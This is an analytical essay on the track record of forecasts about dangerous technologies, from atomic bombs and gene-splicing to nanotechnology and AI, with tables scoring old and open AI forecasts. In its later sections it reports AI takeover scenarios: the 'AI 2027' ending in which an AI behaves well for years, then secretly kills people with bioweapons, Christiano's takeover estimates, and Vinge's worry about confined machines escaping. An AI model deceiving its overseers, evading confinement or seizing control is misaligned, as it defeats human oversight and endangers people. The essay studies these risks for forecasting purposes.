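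Other famous examples are unfair to the forecasters. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in the same passage he explained why people would keep many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained at least one careless error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

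Researchers as a group were more cautious than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The last group was right, because no such AI existed by 2022.

After the early 1970s, few experts discussed human-level AI as likely to arrive soon. In the early 1980s, companies became excited about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Muehlhauser found little sign that people expected these to lead to human-level AI. The collection contained only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power.

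In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the time would not produce general intelligence, and Muehlhauser found the argument impressive in hindsight. The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that research on artificial neural networks had a long-term future but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. He also remarked that technology forecasters are more often too cautious than too bold, because they assume linear progress when growth is exponential.

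### What AI does at the end of 2026

AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI in November. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used it as an example of a problem where nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved, because the solution required an insight that nobody yet had.

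AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

This is the beginning of the process Good described, in which machines help design better machines. But an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass everyone at everything, and OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of those tasks. The intelligence explosion has not happened, although people could reasonably disagree about whether it has started.

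| Forecast | Date given | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988: humanlike performance in a $10,000 computer | 2028 | Open, with the hardware on time |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open, and looks close |
| Moravec, 1999: person-sized household robots | 2010 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1999: robot with human intellect | 2040 | Open |
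| Kurzweil: computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Looks close, or already right under easy rules |
| Legg, 2011: human-level AI | 50% by 2028 | Open, and looks close |

Whether Kurzweil's forecast has come true depends on the rules of the test. In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000, after five minutes of questioning, people would fail to identify the machine at least 30% of the time. That forecast missed its date, but in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's bet requires interviews lasting hours, which give judges far more time to find a weakness.

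The forecasts in the table that have held up may owe something to luck. When forecasters' dates span a century, some will be close to the truth whatever happens, and anyone who always says "twenty years" will eventually be right. People who in 2012 repeated the usual forecast of 16 to 25 years were predicting AI between 2028 and 2037, which now looks quite sensible. Vinge deserves more credit because he fixed his dates, kept them for 17 years and named a sign that would have counted against his forecast.

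### Todd's scores for recent forecasts

Forecasts made since 2024 have mostly underestimated progress, the opposite of Good's error. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions by several groups with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took between six and 18 months.

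Benjamin Todd, a member of a forecasting panel who writes about the prospects for advanced AI, predicted in August 2025 that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most people expected, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, 62 percentage points above his forecast with three months left. He had not expected a score that high until about 2030.

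| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
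| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The largest error is in the last row. In December 2024, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences expected AI to take about thirty years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. It took less than two. Todd had given a 7% chance to AI doing this by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

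Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he could not tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how a steady trend looks on a benchmark. If scores double at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks much less impressive.

Not every forecast about AI was too cautious. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Todd also thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Many of the underestimates, like those in the 2022 tournament, come from the same rapid improvement in a few companies' models, so they are not all separate mistakes.

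The best-known aggressive forecast, the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, was too fast. It described AI going from automating all programming to surpassing people at everything during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in February and found that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July. Todd quotes a range of 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

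### Why nanotechnology went the other way

In 1995, five experts gave *Wired* a date for the molecular assembler. All five dates were too early, and nobody is close to building one. The AI forecasts of the 1960s were also too early, but those of Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg may prove about right. Most of the recent forecasts of AI progress were too late. Yudkowsky's early date for AI missed by much less than his date for nanotechnology.

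Computing power probably explains much of the difference. Moravec and Vinge based their forecasts on it, and it was measurable and kept improving because customers paid for faster computers long before those computers could think. Each year's new chips helped AI researchers, whether or not chip companies believed in AI. An early, imperfect assembler, by contrast, would have been useless to almost everyone, so nobody had much reason to pay for the next one.

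Armstrong and Sotala objected that forecasts based on hardware trends work only if AI needs nothing but hard work and money, which forecasters seldom showed. The objection was reasonable in 2012. Researchers did need new ideas, such as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models use. But faster computers made ideas easier to test, which may be why the insights came roughly when people extending the hardware trends had expected AI.

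Someone who assumed that forecasts of powerful technology are always too early would have been right about forecasts of molecular assemblers in 1995, but not about forecasts of AI in mathematics in 2024.

### The part that nobody has tested

The comparison so far covers only when AI would arrive. In a later paper on AI predictions, Armstrong points out that arguments about the danger of AI are predictions too, but the 95 dates he had studied with Sotala were only about timing. The early forecasters' claims about human survival all concern machines that match or exceed humans in every area, and no such machine exists yet.

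The forecasters disagreed much more about harm than about dates. Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all expected human-level or superhuman machines within the first half of this century. Their expectations for humanity ranged from great benefits to replacement or extinction. Good held both extreme views, 33 years apart. He changed his mind because of how he thought countries would act in a race to build ultraintelligent machines.

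Vinge's argument about confinement is also untested as he stated it. People can study whether present models get around restrictions, but he imagined a confined machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it, and he believed a deeper kind of intelligence would be even harder to predict. Confining a weaker machine would not show that the same methods work on a stronger one.

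Legg's estimate is the only one with a short deadline, since it concerns roughly the first year after human-level AI. If such AI arrived in 2028 and people were still alive at the end of 2029, their survival would favour his lower figure of 5% over his upper figure of 50% by only 1.9 to 1.

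## What the cases share, where they differ, and what follows for AI

Nobody yet knows what machines that surpass people in every field would do. Several older forecasts are equally untested, because the technology never came or the war never happened. The table scores the main forecasts on whether the technology arrived, whether the date was right, and whether the harm occurred. Where the technology already existed, the date is the one the forecaster set for the harm.

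| Forecast | Did the technology arrive? | Was the date right? | Did it do the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb ignites the air (1942) | Yes, in 1945 | No date given | No, and physics rules it out |
| A cobalt bomb could kill everyone (Szilard, 1950) | No government admits to having one | No date given | Untested |
| Nuclear bombs go off within ten years (Snow, 1960) | Already existed | No | No such explosion so far |
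| Nuclear winter might end humanity (1983) | Weapons already existed | No date given | Untested, but extinction looks unlikely |
| Gene-splicing starts an epidemic (1974–76) | Already existed | No date given | Not in routine work |
| Bioterror or bioerror causes a million casualties (Rees) | Already existed | Depends on the origin of COVID-19 | Depends on the origin of COVID-19 |
| Gray goo (1986) | No | Most dates for assemblers have passed | Untested |
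| Nanotechnological war (1999) | No | No | Untested |
| Machines surpass people (from 1965) | Partly | Good was too early; Vinge and Legg may be right | Untested |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 (surveys of 2008 and 2022) | Depends on the cause | Open | Open |

Only two of the predictions, a burning atmosphere and an epidemic from routine gene-splicing, have clearly failed a test. In both cases scientists could study the process in parts without risking the disaster. Most of the other predictions are untested.

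Snow, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and Yudkowsky scored worst, and each had been nearly certain that something would happen by a given date. They were wrong about whether a technology would arrive or whether anyone would use it, so their failures don't show what the technology would have done to people.

Forecasters expected assemblers too early, and since 2024 most have expected advances in AI later than they came.

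The feared mechanism also tended to change once people studied it. Worry about nuclear weapons moved from the atmosphere igniting to fallout and then to smoke. In biology it moved from gut bacteria to altered viruses, and in nanotechnology from runaway accidents to weapons. The newer reasons for worry were sometimes much better than the old ones. For example, the estimate that a nuclear war could starve five billion people comes from models of climate and harvests, which scientists can check. A sceptic could still conclude that the fear came first and people kept finding new reasons for it, and that may be true of some individuals.

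### How well people predict technology in general

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became a leading professional futurist, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from remarkable success to absurd idea. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), about 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate. The best included business computers and cheap worldwide communication, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

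Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive by 2000. He points to another list in the book, of 25 less likely innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Those odds correspond to probabilities from 17% to 83%, so the hundred likelier innovations should all have had probabilities above 83%.

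If Kahn and Wiener gave each of the hundred innovations a 90% chance and 45 happened, their average Brier score was 0.45. Someone who gave each a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is better. Muehlhauser warns that many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation seemed. The evidence that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident is therefore much stronger than the evidence that 45% was a poor result.

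Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts have any value. His argument that AI could make this the most important century for humanity depends on the answer. His article *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a project in which the firm Arb Research searched about a third of the non-fiction by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions. Karnofsky chose these three because their fame came from their stories rather than from accurate predictions. The table covers the predictions they made at least thirty years ahead.

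| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without the ambiguous ones | Share right if those count as wrong | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky considers Asimov's prediction record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected cars that hovered a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did correctly predict that humanity would not die out. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the writer's average time span. The results therefore show more about whether the writers foresaw a technology than about whether they predicted its timing correctly.

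Karnofsky sees accuracy and confidence as separate questions, so he did not ask Arb to score the writers' confidence. He thinks people may often be right about 40–50% of interesting predictions and still look foolish because they present them as near certainties. He also thinks forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than these casual remarks, since researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and state their uncertainty. But Drexler filled a textbook with calculations, and the date he gave for the assembler still passed without one being built, so extra work does not guarantee accuracy.

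A much harsher count started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Of those whose predictions were definite enough to score, Patrick Dixon did best, and he was right 10% of the time. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%, although a business partner has credited him with 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku was right about 3% of the time. Some people who worked in the industries they wrote about did much better, but they were chosen partly because they were already known to have been right.

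The counts disagree largely because the graders used different rules. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. According to Karnofsky, "false" and "weakly false" ratings together outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" ones by almost three to one, which makes Kurzweil right about a quarter of the time. But if one averages the same ratings for each prediction, 32 round to a plain "false", 70 fall in between and only 3 round to a plain "true", an accuracy of 3%.

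The choice of forecasters and predictions matters too. Futurists become famous for bold visions, which usually fail. Trends already under way are much easier to predict, and several of Kurzweil's successes were about such trends, including his prediction that hearing implants would be widely used by 2019.

All these studies are mainly about whether inventions and social changes would happen. They give good reason to doubt someone who is 95% sure that an unbuilt machine will exist in fifteen years, but they provide almost no evidence about how dangerous the machine would be.

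### Do failed warnings discredit the warnings about AI?

The usual argument for giving warnings about AI little weight has three premises: experts have often warned that a new technology would wipe out humanity, those warnings failed, and the warnings about AI are of the same kind.

Experts have given such warnings, but fewer than the argument suggests. Neither Berg's committee nor Snow, for example, predicted extinction. Any list of warnings also depends on who compiles it. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and they were right. Including them would make scientists' warnings look more accurate, though theirs was not about extinction. Only survivors can compile such a list, which may distort the evidence about the most extreme dangers.

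The weakest part of the argument is its claim that all these forecasts failed, because their outcomes differ. The fear that the atmosphere would ignite was completely wrong. The gray goo warning has been wrong only about the technology arriving, so its claim about harm is untested. The low-probability warnings have not failed. Leslie, for example, first gave extinction a 5% chance over 500 years, so he expected humanity to be alive today.

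Nanotechnology is also an imperfect comparison for AI. Nobody has built an assembler, but AI already solves famous mathematical problems and writes most of the leading AI companies' code. The absence of assemblers is evidence about whether a predicted technology will arrive, so it isn't a good reason to distrust warnings about the harm AI could do.

Sceptics have made bad forecasts as well. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, writes that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. One example in the 2022 debate was that the models of the day could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others, but GPT-4 could. Alexander chose the examples to embarrass an opponent, so they are not a fair sample of Pinker's views. They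 also concern only what AI can do, and Pinker could be wrong about that and still be right that it will not kill everyone.

The predicted harm from AI also works differently. People who fear advanced AI expect it to notice obstacles and plan ways around them, which nitrogen and laboratory bacteria cannot do. If they are right, the natural obstacles that prevented earlier disasters are a poor guide to the risk from AI. The history of bombs and bacteria cannot show whether they are right about what AI will be like.

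Part of the argument holds despite these objections. People have repeatedly been too sure of dates and have called a technology inevitable when it was not, as Treder did with molecular manufacturing. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain when superhuman AI will arrive, even though some forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

Detailed stories about how the end will come are also hard to trust, since the details have often changed. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the darker ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. If a story has five such steps and each is 70% likely given the ones before, the whole story has only a 17% chance. But a low chance for one story doesn't make AI safe,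 because it may do harm in many other ways.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most of the scenarios "preposterous", starting with an AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. That is a fair criticism of a scenario, but the technology may still be dangerous. In the gray goo case, Drexler gave up the idea of an accidental swarm but continued to warn about weapons.

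The history of genetic engineering best supports the sceptics. Fears that serious biologists held in 1974 shrank when others tested them. Fears about AI may shrink in the same way, but the tests are harder to design. Martin and Rowe fed mice the kind of bacteria people feared, whereas researchers can only test AI models weaker than the ones people fear most.

The record is therefore a strong reason to doubt confident dates and detailed scenarios, but only a weak reason to doubt that AI far more capable than people would be dangerous.

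### What five escapes are worth

It is tempting to turn the record into a number. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule in the eighteenth century for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, and every possible rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it happens in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

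None of these five feared disasters has happened: a burning atmosphere, a nuclear war, an epidemic from gene-splicing, gray goo and a nanotechnological war. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a chance of 1/7, or about 14%, that the next one will. The rule averages over all possible rates. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of avoiding all five disasters is (1 − p)⁵, so low rates get more weight in the average than high ones.

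The 14% figure depends mostly on choices made before looking at any history, though people who fear AI might cite it as the risk implied by history, and sceptics might reply that it is far below the near certainty of someone like Yudkowsky. The table compares Laplace's starting point with that of someone who starts with a 1% estimate and holds it as firmly as if it came from a hundred earlier cases.

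| Cases without a disaster | Laplace's rule | Starting from a firm 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.98% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

When there is no evidence, Laplace's rule gives any new technology a 50% chance of causing disaster. Few people believe that, and five cases are too few to correct the estimate. Someone who starts with an estimate of 1% would hardly change it after seeing the same five cases.

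The number of cases is just as arbitrary. Nobody has built assemblers, and nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945, so only two of the five cases tested the predicted harm. Leaving out the other three raises the estimate to 25%, because there is less evidence to pull it down from 50%. Adding steam engines, electricity and 93 other inventions that did not end the world lowers it to 1%. The rule also treats all the cases as alike, although a chain reaction in air has little in common with a superhuman AI. And if "disaster" means extinction, no one could ever record a case of it, because no one would survive to do so.

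### Forecasts that are open now

In November 2026 several well-known researchers made AI forecasts that people will soon be able to check, at least in part. The most aggressive came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

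Their largest piece of evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

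METR is uncertain about its estimate and would not be surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's share would be a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the evidence into dates, which range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Some of these methods share data or a model, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

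The group's dates have also moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. The large revision came in November. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had also pushed its dates back, because nothing had arrived. The AI forecasters have a much better reason for revising theirs, since they are reacting to measurements of working systems.

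Anyone can check at the end of 2027 whether the superhuman researcher has arrived, but the answer may be disputed because companies are unlikely to test it by firing all their researchers. If companies pause for a few months, people will also argue over whether that was a substantial slowdown. The forecasters could prevent much of this disagreement by saying now how long a pause would have to last to qualify as substantial, and which public signs would count.

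Paul Christiano's forecast is closer to a claim about harm. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. A permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe, but not necessarily extinction.

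"High risk" is too vague to score, but a week later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover in the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought that if developers do not slow down, the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three and the risk of a takeover is significantly more than 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures imply at least a 30% chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists.

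Other accounts made his estimates sound more exact. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, left out the comparison with 1%. EconoTimes reported a chance of about 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

If there is no takeover by November 2027, the evidence will favour a sceptic who said 1% over Christiano by only 1.1 to 1. If there is none by November 2029, the ratio against a 50% forecast will be about 2 to 1, provided the companies took no precautions. Even then, the absence of a visible takeover might not rule out a later one. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI behaves well for years and strikes only when it no longer needs people.

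Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the largest changes much later. In a joint interview with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He sees a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself fast enough to make about ten years of progress in six months, without needing more computers. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely.

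| Forecaster | Forecast | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, likely in 2027 without a slowdown | End of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | End of 2027 |
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence without a slowdown | November 2027 |
| Christiano | Roughly a 10% chance of an AI takeover | November 2027 |
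| Christiano | High risk of an AI takeover | November 2029 |
| Erdil | AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed | End of 2027 |
| Erdil | 10–20% chance of very rapid self-improvement | November 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation, with a median date of 2040 | 2040 |

Erdil's predictions about games and laundry are easy to check but will not settle the dispute, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 should expect them to come true too. Rapid self-improvement is a better test. If it happens by November 2029, that will favour a 50% forecast over Erdil's upper figure of 20% by 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, that will favour Erdil's figure by 1.6 to 1. Both sides would first need to agree on a deadline, because Patel summarises the disagreement as being about what happens before 2029, and the three years Erdil mentions end almost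 a year later.

None of these is a forecast that everyone will probably be dead within a few years. When Patel suggested that Kokotajlo believed this, Kokotajlo corrected him. Kokotajlo claims that, without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals.

In discussing *AI 2027*, Pinker similarly fails to separate the arrival of human-level AI from the harm it might do. He reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, without a date. He then notes that 2027, the year *AI 2027* gives as most likely, was only six weeks away. But *AI 2027* gives it as the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and in the scenario people die in 2030. If 2027 passed without human-level AI, that would count against the scenario's timing, but it would not test its claims about harm.

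### Rules for making and reading forecasts

The cases suggest some habits that would make the next forecasts easier to judge.

- Give separate probabilities for arrival and for harm given arrival. Legg did this in 2011, but Alexander's one in five to one in three combines the two.
- Fix a date and keep it, as Vinge did and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology did not.
- Choose events whose outcome people will be able to establish. The bet between Rees and Pinker failed this test, and Pinker now argues that bets should be about verifiable predictions.
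- State any conditions in advance, and precisely enough to prevent arguments like the one over Snow's forecast and the test ban of 1963.
- Look for a part of the danger that is safe to test, as physicists did with nitrogen and biologists did with mice. Both groups learned more this way than they could have by waiting for a disaster.
- Allow for mistakes in the reasoning, such as the reaction that the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked.
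- Count sources of evidence, not names. The five experts who gave *Wired* a date for the assembler did not provide five separate pieces of evidence.
- Read the original words. Other people's retellings distorted both Compton's three in a million and Rees's even odds.

Building a plan on a single forecast is also dangerous. Suppose an adviser gives a war an 80% chance and proposes a crash programme that would halve that chance but add a 15% risk of some other catastrophe. If the adviser is right, the programme removes 40 percentage points of risk and adds 15. If the real chance of war is 20%, the programme removes only 10 points and still adds 15, which makes the world more dangerous. Yudkowsky's plan to prevent a nanotechnological war by hurrying AI had this weakness.

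A plan should therefore still make sense if the forecast behind it is badly wrong. Berg's moratorium met this standard because it delayed biologists by some months and they could end it when they learned more. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. If Lifland and colleagues' dates are wrong, a pause would delay useful technology and might let less careful developers catch up, but governments and companies could lift it. Continuing at full speed also relies on a forecast, because it is safe only if superhuman AI is still far off or turns out to be harmless.
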